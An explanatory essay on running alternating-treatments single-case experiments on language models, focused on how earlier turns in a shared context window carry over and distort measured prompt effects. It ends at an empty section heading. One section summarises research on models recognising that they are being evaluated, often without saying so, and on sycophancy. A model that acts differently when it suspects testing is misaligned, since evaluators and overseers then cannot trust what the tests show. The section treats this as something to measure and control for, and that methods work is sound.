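# Alternating-treatments designs for language models, and carryover in the context window

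## Prompt experiments, context windows and single-case designs

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and a prompt experiment tests how changing the input changes the output. In the simplest form, the experimenter writes two prompts that differ in one respect, sends each to the same model many times, and scores every reply by a fixed rule. The prompts, instructions or settings being compared are the conditions, and a trial is one scored reply under one condition. A single trial per condition is weak evidence because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an admission of ignorance on one trial and a confident guess on the next. The result for a condition is therefore a rate or an average across trials.

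In *MacBehaviour*, Duan, Li and Cai (2024) present a software package for running such experiments and test it on a small one. They asked three models to complete sentence fragments about people with invented names, which ended in either an open syllable (Pelcra) or a closed one (Pelcrad), and recorded whether the completion called the person "she" or "he". When each fragment appeared in a separate conversation, GPT-3.5 used feminine pronouns for 68% of the open names and 8% of the closed ones. The two prompts differ by a single consonant, which leaves very little room for confounds.

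The package also allows a second arrangement, in which the trials follow one another in one conversation, as they normally would when a psychologist tests a person. This is one way to apply an alternating-treatments design, which behaviour analysts use to compare conditions by switching rapidly between them in a single case. Whether the two arrangements should produce the same results depends on what a model retains from one trial to the next.

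### What a model retains between turns

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it converts input into output. They stay fixed while people use the model, so a user's first message doesn't change the weights that produce the reply to the second. Changing them takes further training, which Anthropic's *Glossary* calls fine-tuning.

Models can refer back to earlier messages because software sends those messages again with each new one. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so a program must supply the old messages along with the new one to continue a conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that requests to Claude models also include the full history by default. The context window is the text that a model can read when it produces its next reply, including any earlier turns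 that the software has kept. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory", as distinct from the training data.

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. An episode is one complete conversation or agent run, starting from an empty context.

Duan and colleagues print the message lists that their package sends, which show how carryover can occur. For the first trial, the list holds one item, a request to complete a fragment about Pelcra, who was sick. For the second trial in the same conversation, it holds three: the Pelcra request, the model's completion (in which Pelcra is "she"), and a new request about Steban. The input for the second trial therefore includes a pronoun that the model chose in the first.

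Some services hide this from the programmer. OpenAI can store a conversation on its servers, so the program sends only an identifier and the new message, but the company still bills every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation as input. Anthropic lets developers write the earlier assistant messages themselves, so an experimenter can give a model a conversation history that never happened.

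Systems also differ in what they keep in the context window. Recent Claude models keep the "thinking" text of earlier turns by default, whereas Anthropic's interface removes it for older models. In long conversations, the software may drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. An experimenter who wants to know what a model received on trial 30 should save the request itself, as the Duan package does in a column of its output file.

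Duan and colleagues ran their name experiment in both arrangements, with these rates of feminine pronouns:

| Model | Separate conversations: open / closed names | Shared conversation: open / closed names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68% / 8% | 64% / 34% |
| Llama-2 7B | 63% / 12% | 38% / 11% |
| Vicuna-1.5 13B | 36% / 7% | 42% / 21% |

The gap between conditions is smaller in the shared conversation for all three models, and for GPT-3.5 it falls from 60 points to 30. This reduction can't all be attributed to the earlier trials, because the instructions appeared only once, at the start, in the shared conversation but were repeated with every fragment in the separate ones. The limit on reply length also differed. The study was designed to validate the package rather than to compare the two arrangements, so it did not hold these details constant. Still, the same materials and models gave quite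 different estimates of the same effect.

### One case as its own comparison

Most experiments in medicine and psychology compare the average result of a group that receives a treatment with that of a group that does not. These averages can hide the fact that a treatment that helps most patients does nothing for some and harms others. Single-case designs instead compare a patient with the treatment to the same patient without it, so differences between people cannot explain the result. Tanious and Onghena (2019), in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, define these designs by repeated measurements of one entity under different levels of at least one variable that the experimenter controls.

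Daza (2026) explains in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* that the difference between the outcomes under two treatments is what matters to a patient, but only one of those outcomes can occur at any given moment. Group trials get around this by averaging over people. Single-case studies average over periods in one person's life, which works only if the effect recurs in roughly the same form each time.

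Time then becomes the main rival explanation, because a patient who improves after starting a treatment might have improved that week anyway. Single-case researchers address this through replication. They introduce the treatment, withdraw it and introduce it again, checking whether the behaviour changes each time. To find out whether a result holds more widely, they repeat the experiment with further cases and examine each one separately, instead of pooling them as a group study would.

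The best-known plan of this kind is the ABAB reversal design. The experimenter measures the behaviour several times without the treatment (phase A), several times with it (phase B), and then repeats both phases. Guidelines require at least three measurements in each phase and three opportunities to see an effect. Each change of phase is one opportunity, so ABAB, with three changes, is the shortest alternating sequence that qualifies. The design works only if the behaviour moves back towards its starting level when the treatment stops.

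It does not always do so. Tanious and Onghena reanalyse the case of a 35-year-old woman with a brain injury whose standard occupational therapy alternated with a programme built around stages of information processing. Over 24 measurements, six to a phase, her average task score rose from about 30% to 64%, fell to 54% when the programme stopped, and rose to 86% when it resumed. The score was higher in both programme phases than in the baselines before them, but the second baseline was far above the first. She may have kept some of what she had learned, or she may have been recovering regardless of the programme, and the four averages are consistent with either explanation.

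Applying this logic to a language model is a fairly close analogy. The case is one model, at a fixed version and with fixed settings. Whether a certain sentence changes that model's replies is a question about one case, and an average over twenty models would not settle it. A model is easier to study than a patient in one respect, because the experimenter can open two new conversations and put one version of a question to the model in each, from an identical starting point. The replies still vary randomly, so the experimenter still needs to repeat each trial. In a typical example, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of how careful models are about causal claims, reports ten repetitions of each prompt, each in its own session to keep trials from contaminating each other. It also cautions that ten replies to one prompt are repeated draws from the model's output for that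 prompt. They carry less information than replies to ten different prompts would.

### The running example

The examples from here on use an invented experiment. In condition A, the prompt is a question. In condition B, it is a question of the same kind with "Say so if you are unsure" added. All the questions are unanswerable, such as what an unnamed stranger ate for breakfast last Tuesday, and each reply is scored on whether it admits uncertainty. Suppose that when every trial has a fresh context, containing nothing from earlier trials, 40% of replies admit uncertainty under A and 70% do under B. This difference of 30 percentage points is the isolated effect.

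Now suppose that the experimenter runs the trials in a single conversation, in the order A, B, A.

| Trial | Condition | What the request contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Question 1 |
| 2 | B | Question 1, its reply, question 2 with the added sentence |
| 3 | A | Question 1, its reply, question 2 with the added sentence, its reply, question 3 |

The third trial counts as an A trial because its newest message lacks the added sentence. But the context window still contains that sentence, one turn back, along with the reply to question 2. If that reply expressed uncertainty, it gives the model an example to follow.

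If a model behaves as its developer intends, there is reason to expect it to apply the sentence to later questions too, though it might treat it as a remark about question 2 only. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should act, a user's instruction continues to apply until a later message of equal authority contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. Condition A omits the instruction but does not cancel it.

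The *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour, while *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) measured actual behaviour. It used conversations in which a model had first answered a question correctly and then adopted a false claim under pressure. The researchers sent the same final request, to answer from its own knowledge and disregard prior claims, either at the end of that conversation or in a fresh context. One model gave 41 correct answers out of 46 in the fresh context and 16 with the full history. It gave 42 after a neutral exchange, so the drop was not caused simply by having an earlier turn. Two other models barely changed with the full history, from 32 to 30 correct out of 34 and from 29 to 27 out of 31. These results provide little evidence of how large the influence would be in the running example, because sustained pressure towards a falsehood is a much stronger history than one mild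 sentence, and because the model had already given way in every case tested. The influence also depends on the kind of behaviour. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) held the question fixed, varied what came before it, and found more influence on refusals and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than on factual errors.

The order of trials can change the measured effect even when the model, questions and conditions stay the same. In the limiting case, the added sentence works as well on every later turn as on its own. An A trial then has a 40% chance of an admission before the first B trial and a 70% chance after it. In the order AABB, the experimenter would expect 40% under A and 70% under B, the correct difference of 30 points. In the order ABAB, the two A trials have rates of 40% and 70%, which average 55%, so the expected difference shrinks to 15 points. In the order BBAA, both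 conditions have a rate of 70%, so the expected difference is zero.

AABB gives the right figure here only because nothing else in the example changes as the conversation goes on. In practice, every B trial would come late, with more text in the window, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the text grows. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* had a related problem in its second experiment, where a prompt asking the model to correct itself always followed the model's first answer in the same session. The paper acknowledges that it could not attribute the improvement to the prompt alone, because the model was also reconsidering with its earlier answer still in the window. It suggests a control that puts the original question and the request for correction together in a new session.

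## What an alternating-treatments design is

An alternating-treatments design compares conditions by rapidly alternating them in a single case. Psychologists had already used the design under three names: multielement baseline design, multiple schedule design and randomization design. Barlow and Hayes (1979), in *Alternating treatments design*, described it as "little used and often confused" and proposed the present name as more descriptive.

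The older names are still used. "Multiple schedule" comes from the animal laboratory, where a pigeon might earn food under one rule while a red light is on and under another while a green light is on. "Multielement" is common in clinical work. In *Quantitative Techniques and Graphical Representations for Interpreting Results from Alternating Treatment Design*, Manolov, Tanious and Onghena treat the alternating-treatments design as a type of multielement design. They add that some writers use "multielement" for experiments on the circumstances in which a behaviour occurs, and "alternating treatments" for comparisons of interventions.

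In an alternating-treatments design, the experimenter gives each treatment separately, in closely spaced sessions, and alternates the order (Watson, Singh and Winton, 1985, *Comparing Interventions Using the Alternating Treatments Design*). The experimenter does not wait for the behaviour to settle before switching. Tanious and Onghena point out that the design, unlike a reversal design, requires no minimum number of consecutive measurements under one condition. The guidelines that Manolov and colleagues cite allow at most two consecutive sessions of the same condition and ask for at least five measurements per condition overall.

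Each condition also has a distinct signal that the subject can perceive and that is present only during that condition. The experimenter counterbalances the conditions across times of day, rooms and staff, so that the effect of a good time slot isn't mistaken for the effect of a treatment. The experimenter then plots the results on one graph, with one line joining all the measurements under A and another joining all those under B. These lines are called data paths, and the experimenter compares the conditions by looking at how far apart they are.

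### A classroom example

McCullough, Cornell, McDaniel and Mueller (1974) compared two treatments for the disruptive behaviour of one six-year-old boy in a first-grade classroom. Under both treatments, the adults praised him when he cooperated. Under one, they ignored him when he did not, and under the other, they briefly took him out of the room when he misbehaved. The comparison took four days, with a session each morning and afternoon, and the teacher and an aide shared the sessions.

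Had one treatment always come in the morning, a child who is calmer before lunch would have made it look better than it was. The same goes for a treatment that only the teacher gave. Eight sessions are just enough to pair each treatment once with every combination of time and adult, and the following schedule, drawn up here as an illustration, does so:

| Day | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
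| 1 | A, teacher | B, aide |
| 2 | B, teacher | A, aide |
| 3 | A, aide | B, teacher |
| 4 | B, aide | A, teacher |

Each treatment gets two mornings and two afternoons, and two sessions with each adult. With this arrangement, the boy can no longer tell from the time or the adult which treatment is in force, so he needs some other signal, such as an announcement at the start of the session.

### How it differs from neighbouring designs

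A reversal design would have taken much longer. An ABAB design needs at least three measurements per phase, or twelve sessions in total, and researchers must withdraw an effective treatment for a whole phase to show that it was working. In an alternating design, the subject soon returns to the better treatment after a session of the other one.

Rapid switching also removes the need for a stable baseline. A reversal design compares a treatment with the phase before it, so a baseline that is already rising makes the comparison unreliable. When the conditions alternate, a steady rise lifts both data paths, and the experimenter can still see the gap between them. Manolov and colleagues add that an outside event is unlikely to coincide with every switch, and that a short study leaves less time for gradual changes such as maturation. The experimenter can also compare two treatments directly, without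 an untreated condition.

These advantages depend on treatments that start and stop working quickly, and on behaviour that can change back. Manolov and colleagues recommend ABAB when an effect takes time to appear or wear off. The woman with a brain injury in the reversal study described earlier still had fairly high task scores after her programme stopped. Under rapid alternation, such a lasting change would have raised the scores in the untreated sessions too.

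Learning is an obvious case of behaviour that doesn't change back, so researchers who study teaching give each condition its own material. *Effects of Antecedent and Consequence Secondary Targets on Intraverbal Teaching* used this "adapted" alternating-treatments design to compare ways of teaching what people in various professions do. One set of five professions included farmer and dentist, another included plumber and doctor, and the names in each set totalled ten syllables. Knowing that farmers grow food doesn't help a learner say what plumbers do. The running example uses a new question in every trial for the same reason.

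The two designs can also be combined. *The role of re‐presentation in the treatment of liquid expulsion* reports a clinical study of participants who spat out their drinks. The researchers used reversals with most participants to show that the main treatment, keeping the cup in place, was responsible for the improvement. They then alternated two versions of that treatment, with and without presenting the expelled liquid again, to test which worked better.

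In a simultaneous-treatment design, by contrast, the experimenter makes both treatments available at once and the subject chooses between them. This measures preference, and the preferred treatment may not be the more effective one. For example, a child might always choose the treatment that involves less work but learn more from the other. Researchers used the two names loosely. McCullough and colleagues used "simultaneous treatment design" in their paper's title, although the boy had no choice of treatment, and Shapiro, Kazdin and McGonigle used "simultaneous- or alternating-treatments design" in the title of a 1982 paper. To use a simultaneous-treatment design with a language model, an experimenter would put both versions of a prompt in one message and ask the model which it would rather answer. That wouldn't show how often the model admits uncertainty under either version.

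### The design applied to a language model

When a language model is the case, its fixed settings include the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the available tools and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Anything that differs between A and B can't be part of the case. Jeong's *M-CARE* (2026), a format for clinical case reports on individual AI models, is a useful example of how to record these details. Each report opens with the model's name, version and provider, its system prompt and persona instructions, and how the observer accessed the model.

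For a language model, the counterpart of a session can be a turn or an episode, so the design has two forms. Within-context alternation switches conditions between turns of the same episode. Between-context alternation switches conditions between episodes, each of which starts in a fresh context.

Four trials of the running example might follow the order ABBA. In within-context alternation, the experimenter opens one conversation and sends question 1 as it stands, questions 2 and 3 with "Say so if you are unsure" added, and question 4 as it stands. By the time the model answers question 4, its context window also holds three earlier questions, three replies and two copies of the added sentence. In between-context alternation, the experimenter sends the same four messages in the same order but opens a new conversation for each, so the context window holds only question 4 when the model answers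 it.

Order matters less in the second form, because one conversation can't affect the next unless a memory feature passes text between them. Alternation is still worth the small effort, because a provider may change the model or the software around it partway through a study. If the experimenter ran every A trial on Monday and every B trial on Tuesday, an update on Monday night would look like an effect of the added sentence.

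Whether between-context alternation still counts as a single-case design depends on what the subject is. Duan and colleagues compare their one-trial-per-conversation arrangement to a human study in which each participant completes a single trial. On that view, ten conversations resemble ten participants, and nothing alternates within any of them. If the subject is instead the model's weights, the ten conversations are ten measurements of one subject. The second view fits the question here, which is whether a prompt changes this model's replies. Still, like trials with separate participants, these trials share no history, whereas the boy's morning and afternoon sessions did.

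No published study appears to use an alternating-treatments design on a language model and call it that. The Duan package comes close, since researchers can label each trial with a condition when they run the trials in a shared conversation. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reviews twelve papers that run economic experiments on language models, and notes that researchers can ask their questions in separate dialogues or over several turns of one dialogue.

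*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares conditions repeatedly but does not alternate them. It gave a model each of 50 tasks under six conditions, in 300 separate episodes. In every episode, the model had a broken tool that always returned the same error. The conditions differed in the message that arrived once the model had failed at least five times and its output had become unusually unpredictable. Several messages varied the content and tone of the advice, and one was another message with its words in scrambled order. Comparing the conditions task by task removes differences between tasks, much as a single-case design removes differences between people. However, the episodes ran in parallel, so the conditions had no order in time and there are no data paths to draw. Jeong's case reports each study a single case, but the format doesn't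 prescribe a schedule of rapidly alternating conditions. Applying the design's rules to language models therefore rests mostly on analogy, with direct evidence only on particular points.

### Telling the conditions apart

The requirement of a distinct signal is awkward to apply to language models. In the animal laboratory, a pigeon that couldn't tell the red light from the green wouldn't know which rule applied. Its two data paths might overlap even though the rules were very different, because the experimenter would be measuring the bird's eyesight rather than the effects of the rules.

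In the running example, the added sentence is both the treatment and its signal. In a fresh context, no other signal is needed, because the model doesn't need to know about the other condition. In a shared conversation, if the model assumes the instruction still applies, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives it some reason to, it receives no signal that condition A has returned. The experimenter could add "Answer the next question as you normally would" at the start of each A trial, but then condition A would include an instruction and would no longer be the plain question the experiment set out to test.

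Some conditions have no signal. One is temperature, which *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* singles out as a design choice peculiar to experiments on language models. A higher temperature changes the choice of words directly, and nothing in the model's input records the setting. Two temperatures can therefore have different effects without the model telling them apart. However, replies written at one temperature would remain in a shared conversation after the experimenter switched to the other.

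When both conditions appear in one context, making them easy to tell apart may reveal what the experiment compares. Researchers who study people worry about demand effects, in which participants guess the hypothesis and act to fit it. Evidence from survey research is fairly reassuring. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment on automated nuclear systems that showed the same respondents more than one condition, cites a large study by Mummolo and Peterson that found minimal evidence of demand effects. It also cites work by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, who got similar answers whether or not the same people saw both conditions, with standard errors 20% to 58% lower when they did.

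That reassurance may not extend to language models, because their training text includes accounts of famous experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language-model agents and found that some well-known effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Adding one sentence that gave the agent a persona could erase, weaken or reverse an effect, depending on the effect.

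Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note at the start of each prompt identifying it as part of an evaluation. The note reduced the bias for almost all the models. This is good evidence that the information affects a model's behaviour once the model has it, but an explicit note is a much stronger cue than a series of suspiciously similar questions.

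How often models recognise a test without a note is harder to establish, because they may not mention it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude:

| Model | Identified the test when asked afterwards | Mentioned it unprompted |
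|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Anyone who counted only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often. But Donnelly and colleagues point out that asking afterwards may prompt a recognition that played no part in the original answers.

The form of the questions also affects whether a model treats a prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues had another model judge whether the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, treated each prompt as a test question. The judge found that it did on 43% of items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on 7.5% of messages from real users. An experiment that asks a series of short, unanswerable questions probably looks more like TruthfulQA than like ordinary use.

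Researchers have also looked inside models for signs that they recognize tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. For all six, the classifiers separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The classifiers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real conversations, which differ in style and subject. A classifier might pick up those differences without detecting anything like a belief about being tested. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a particular symbol whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and none of the internal methods they tried could reliably predict the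 symbol.

Test recognition distorts a comparison between conditions less when it is equally common in each condition. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared hints in the user's message with hints in a tool's output, and judged from the models' reasoning how often they treated the exchange as an evaluation. The rates averaged 2.7% for user messages and 0.9% for tool output, and on 11 of 15 models they stayed below 5% in every condition. The paper warns that this imbalance could have inflated the difference between conditions, but removing the transcripts that showed awareness shrank the difference by no more than 0.002 on any model. The check is easy to copy, though it can only detect recognition that a model writes down.

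None of these studies tested whether alternating two conditions in one conversation leads a model to work out what the experimenter is comparing. An experimenter could test this by copying a finished conversation and asking, in the copy, what the questions had been testing, which would leave the original unchanged. A correct answer would show that the model could at least infer the comparison from the text when asked.

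### Reading the results by eye

Behaviour analysts have traditionally judged these experiments from the graph. They look at the vertical distance between the two data paths, whether that distance persists from beginning to end, and whether the paths cross. In the running example, a path of single trials would jump between 0% and 100%, so each figure in the invented table below is a percentage of 20 replies. In the fresh-context column, each row's replies come from 20 new conversations. In the shared-conversation column, every row uses the same 20 conversations, which run through all ten turns in the order shown.

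| Position | Condition | Fresh contexts | Shared conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | B | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | B | 75% | 65% |
| 4 | A | 35% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 65% | 75% |
| 6 | A | 50% | 70% |
| 7 | A | 35% | 65% |
| 8 | B | 80% | 70% |
| 9 | A | 40% | 75% |
| 10 | B | 60% | 70% |

With fresh contexts, the A path stays between 35% and 50% and the B path between 60% and 80%. The paths never cross, so a reader would conclude that the sentence raises the rate of admissions. The size of the effect is less certain, since the difference between neighbouring trials ranges from 15 points (positions 5 and 6) to 45 (positions 7 and 8).

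Manolov and colleagues describe several calculations that make such judgements less subjective. One averages the vertical distance between the paths, reading a path's value from its connecting line wherever the other condition was running. For the fresh contexts this gives 32.5 points. Another averages the differences within pairs of neighbouring measurements, here the five pairs from positions 1 and 2 to positions 9 and 10, and gives 30 points. It uses only observed values, but it works best when the order divides neatly into pairs. A cruder method counts how often one path is above the other and compares the count with what chance would produce. B is higher at all eight positions where both paths exist. Randomization tests attach a probability to the difference.

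Published data are often less tidy. *A proposal for the assessment of replication of effects* re-examines a comparison of two kinds of instructional video for teaching conversation to four autistic adolescents. Neither kind was clearly better for all four. For two of them, the data paths seemed to separate towards the end, but in opposite directions. Averaging over the four would have hidden this. A separation that appears only in the last few sessions is also weak evidence for any one participant.

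In the shared conversation, the A path starts 30 points below B, reaches 60% by position 4 and is above B at position 9. The average vertical distance between the paths is 7.5 points, and neighbouring pairs differ by 8 on average. The fresh contexts show that the added sentence has a large effect, which carried over to most of the A trials in the shared conversation. An experimenter who had only the shared results might reasonably conclude that the sentence does very little, because the paths run close together whether a treatment has little effect or its effect carries over. The only hint of carryover in those results is the first A trial, which came before the model had received the sentence, and a single early point is easy to dismiss as noise.

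## How one condition can interfere with another

In the invented table above, the added sentence raised the rate of admissions by 30 points when every trial had a fresh context, but by only 8 points in the shared conversation. This is an example of multiple-treatment interference, in which a condition has a different effect when mixed with others than it has alone. Campbell and Stanley described the problem in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), a handbook for education researchers. It can arise whenever one subject receives more than one treatment, because the experimenter usually can't undo the first before giving the second.

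Barlow and Hayes distinguished three kinds of interference. Sequential confounding comes from a condition's place in the overall order, carryover comes from the conditions before it, and alternation effects come from switching between conditions.

### Sequential confounding

*Timeout Duration and the Suppression of Deviant Behavior in Children* (White, Nielsen and Johnson, 1972) shows how much a condition's place in the order can matter. The study compared 1, 15 and 30 minutes of isolation as a response to aggression, tantrums and self-injury in 20 people with intellectual disabilities who lived in institutions. Each received all three durations, in an order that varied between participants, with a return to baseline after each one.

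The two longer durations reduced the behaviour by 35% on average, with little difference between them. The 1-minute duration worked best when it came before the longer ones, and its effect became less reliable the later it came. An experimenter who always started with 1 minute would have reported a better result for it than one who always ended with it. Returning to baseline between treatments did not prevent this order effect.

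The order effect has at least two possible explanations. A child who has already spent half an hour in the isolation room may find one minute trivial, which would be carryover from the longer durations. Or time-outs of any length may become less effective with repetition. In that case, 15 and 30 minutes should also have worked less well when they came late, but the study's abstract mentions an order effect only for 1 minute. This suggests carryover but doesn't prove it.

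In the running example, an experimenter might run ten A trials and then ten B trials in one conversation. By the eleventh question, the model's context window contains ten questions that nobody could answer. The model might start to admit uncertainty more often for that reason alone, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the change to the added sentence.

### Carryover: induction and contrast

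Carryover is the influence of an earlier condition on a reply given under a later one. It can make the results under the two conditions more alike, which is called induction, or more different, which is called contrast. Both terms come from animal experiments. In a typical case of contrast, a pigeon that stops getting food for pecking at a green light often pecks faster at a red one, even though the rule for the red light hasn't changed.

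Induction or contrast could have happened in the classroom comparison described earlier. If it was induction, the boy might have behaved well during an afternoon of being ignored because he remembered being taken out of the room that morning. If it was contrast, he might have realised that nobody was going to remove him this time, and misbehaved more than he would have if the adults had always ignored him.

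In the running example, induction occurs if the model still follows "Say so if you are unsure" on the next A turn, which might raise the rate of admissions on that turn from 40% to 50%. Contrast occurs if the model treats the sentence's absence as a sign that the user now wants an answer rather than hedging, which might lower the rate to 30%. A human assistant could reasonably read the conversation either way, so the direction of carryover has to be measured.

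Contrast is harder for an experimenter to notice than induction, because it separates the data paths, which is the result the experimenter was hoping for. Induction brings the paths together, a disappointing result that may prompt the experimenter to look for what went wrong.

### Alternation effects

The pace of switching can also affect the results. In *Multiple Treatment Interference in the Alternating Treatments Design* (1987), McGonigle, Rojahn and colleagues varied the time between treatments in two small studies. Their work followed a 1982 paper on interference by Shapiro, Kazdin and McGonigle.

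The first study compared four treatments for mouthing (putting hands or objects in the mouth) in a boy with a severe intellectual disability. His behaviour did not differ consistently between treatments when they were one minute apart. Differences emerged when the researchers lengthened the interval to 120 minutes, and disappeared when they returned to one minute. The second study compared two treatments for another boy's disruptive behaviour. The results again differed only after the interval increased to 120 minutes, but this time the differences remained when the researchers returned to one minute.

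The first boy's results are better evidence that the interval mattered, because the effect appeared and disappeared as the interval changed. The second boy might have begun to respond differently to the treatments just because he had had more sessions. Or the long interval may have helped him learn to tell the treatments apart, and he could still do so once the interval was short again. In both studies, an experimenter who had used only the one-minute interval could have concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

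When conditions share a conversation, a language model receives the same history whether the next message is sent after a minute or two hours, so a longer wait would not reduce carryover. Neutral turns could put more text between the conditions, but the old instruction would stay in the context window unless the software removed it.

Switching between conditions may still have its own effect on a language model. A sentence that appears in every other message stands out more than one that appears in every message, so the model might follow it more closely. Changing the condition every turn would then give different results from changing it every ten turns, even with the same number of trials under each condition.

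### How carryover changes the measured difference

A simple equation shows how carryover distorts a comparison. Let Y_t be the score on trial t, which is 1 if the reply admits uncertainty and 0 if it does not. Then suppose that

Y_t = m + d·z_t + c·z_(t−1) + error

Here z_t is 1 if trial t is a B trial and 0 if it is an A trial, and z_(t−1) is the same indicator for the previous trial. The first trial has no predecessor, so its z_(t−1) is 0. The error is random and averages zero.

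The other three symbols are fixed numbers. The rate on an A trial with no B trial before it is m, or 0.40 in the running example. The added sentence changes the rate on its own turn by d, the isolated effect of 0.30, and the rate on the next turn by c, the carryover. Since the sentence raises the rate of admissions, a positive c means induction and a negative c means contrast.

Now suppose that the conditions strictly alternate, ABABAB and so on, for a long time. Every B trial follows an A trial, so the average under B is m + d. Every A trial except the first follows a B trial, so the average under A is very nearly m + c. The difference between the two averages is

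(m + d) − (m + c) = d − c

The experimenter wanted to measure d, the difference between the rates under B and A without carryover, which is 0.30 here. If the carryover c is +0.10, the rate under A rises from 40% to 50% while the rate under B stays at 70%, so the measured difference is 0.20. If c is −0.10, the rate under A falls to 30% and the measured difference is 0.40.

If c is larger than d, the measured difference has the wrong sign. This is conceivable here because the added sentence and the reply to it might together influence the next answer more than the sentence alone influenced that reply.

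In a short series, the first A trial noticeably affects the result because it has no carryover. For the order ABAB, the expected difference is d − c/2. This is why ABAB gave a difference of 15 points in the limiting case described earlier, where the sentence works as well on later turns as on its own turn. With c at 0.30, a long alternating series would give a difference of zero.

Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. Under strict alternation, the previous condition is always the opposite of the current one, so z_(t−1) equals 1 − z_t. Substituting this into the equation gives

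Y_t = (m + c) + (d − c)·z_t + error

The data can provide estimates of m + c and d − c, but not of c or d separately. A measured difference of 0.20 could mean an isolated effect of 0.30 with some induction, an effect of 0.20 with no carryover, or an effect of 0.10 with some contrast. Running a thousand more trials would make the estimate of the difference more precise, but would not distinguish between these three possibilities.

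Carryover can also make a treatment appear to have an effect on its own turn when it has none. If the direct effect d is zero, the measured difference is −c, where c is the carryover, so a treatment that helps only a little on later turns looks harmful.

*Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* (Blackston, Chapple and colleagues, 2019) estimated how often such mistakes would occur in simulated medical trials. Each simulated patient went through three cycles, each with one period on a new therapy and one on a placebo. The researchers added a fixed amount, the carryover, to the outcome of any period that followed the therapy. Their statistical test should have found a nonexistent effect in 5% of trials. With a carryover of 0.10, it did so in 14% to 15%, depending on how much patients and measurements varied, and with a carryover of 0.15,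 in 23% to 27%. For comparison, the researchers regarded a true effect of 0.25 as moderate.

When the therapy did work, carryover made the effect harder to detect. In three of the four variability settings, a carryover of 0.10 raised the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detection from 30 to 40. Blackston and colleagues also tried adding a term for the previous period's treatment to their analysis, similar to c·z_(t−1) above. They describe the resulting error rates and power as "nearly identical", so it is unclear whether the term brought false positives back down to 5%. It could not do so in a long, strictly alternating series, because the data can't separate the previous treatment's effect from the current one's.

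### When carryover affects one condition more than the other

The equation assumes that a B trial shifts the next trial by the same amount whichever condition comes next, which is doubtful in the running example. If induction occurs because the model keeps following the earlier instruction, it should affect A turns but have little effect on B turns, which already include the instruction. Contrast depends on the instruction being absent, so it should affect only A turns.

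An interaction term allows for this:

Y_t = m + d·z_t + c·z_(t−1) + g·z_t·z_(t−1) + error

The new term applies only when the current and previous trials are both B trials. If carryover affects only A trials, g equals −c, so the two cancel when one B trial follows another.

The table below gives the expected rates for the running example under five assumptions. The last two columns give the difference between B and A in percentage points, first for a long, strictly alternating series and then for long conversations that each use only one condition.

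| Carryover | A after A | B after A | A after B | B after B | Alternating | B only minus A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% | 30 | 30 |
| Induction on both conditions (c = 0.10, g = 0) | 40% | 70% | 50% | 80% | 20 | 40 |
| Induction on A turns only (c = 0.10, g = −0.10) | 40% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 20 | 30 |
| Contrast on both conditions (c = −0.10, g = 0) | 40% | 70% | 30% | 60% | 40 | 20 |
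| Contrast on A turns only (c = −0.10, g = 0.10) | 40% | 70% | 30% | 70% | 40 | 30 |

Strict alternation never puts two B trials in a row, so the interaction does not affect its result. The experimenter would get 20 points from either version of induction and could not tell which was occurring. An order in which each condition follows A and B equally often removes c from the comparison but leaves half of g.

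With an interaction, the sentence changes the rate by d after an A trial and by d + g after a B trial. For instance, if induction affects only A turns, adding the sentence raises the rate from 40% to 70% (30 points) after an A turn, but from 50% to 70% (20 points) after a B turn.

Both equations also assume that carryover lasts for a single trial, which suits a drug that wears off better than text that stays in the context window. If one B trial instead raised the rate by 10 points on every later trial, under both conditions, both data paths in a long alternating series would rise by 10 points. The difference between them would still be 30, which is correct. Lasting carryover distorts the comparison when it affects the conditions unequally, as in the limiting case, where it raises the rate only on A turns.

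A zero for c means that an earlier A turn and an earlier B turn have the same influence, which may not be zero. When the model answers a plain question with a confident guess, that answer is also an example for it to follow, and might lower the rate of admissions on the next turn. If B turns lowered the rate by the same amount, c would be zero even though both rates were lower than in fresh contexts.

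### Isolated effects and effects in sequence

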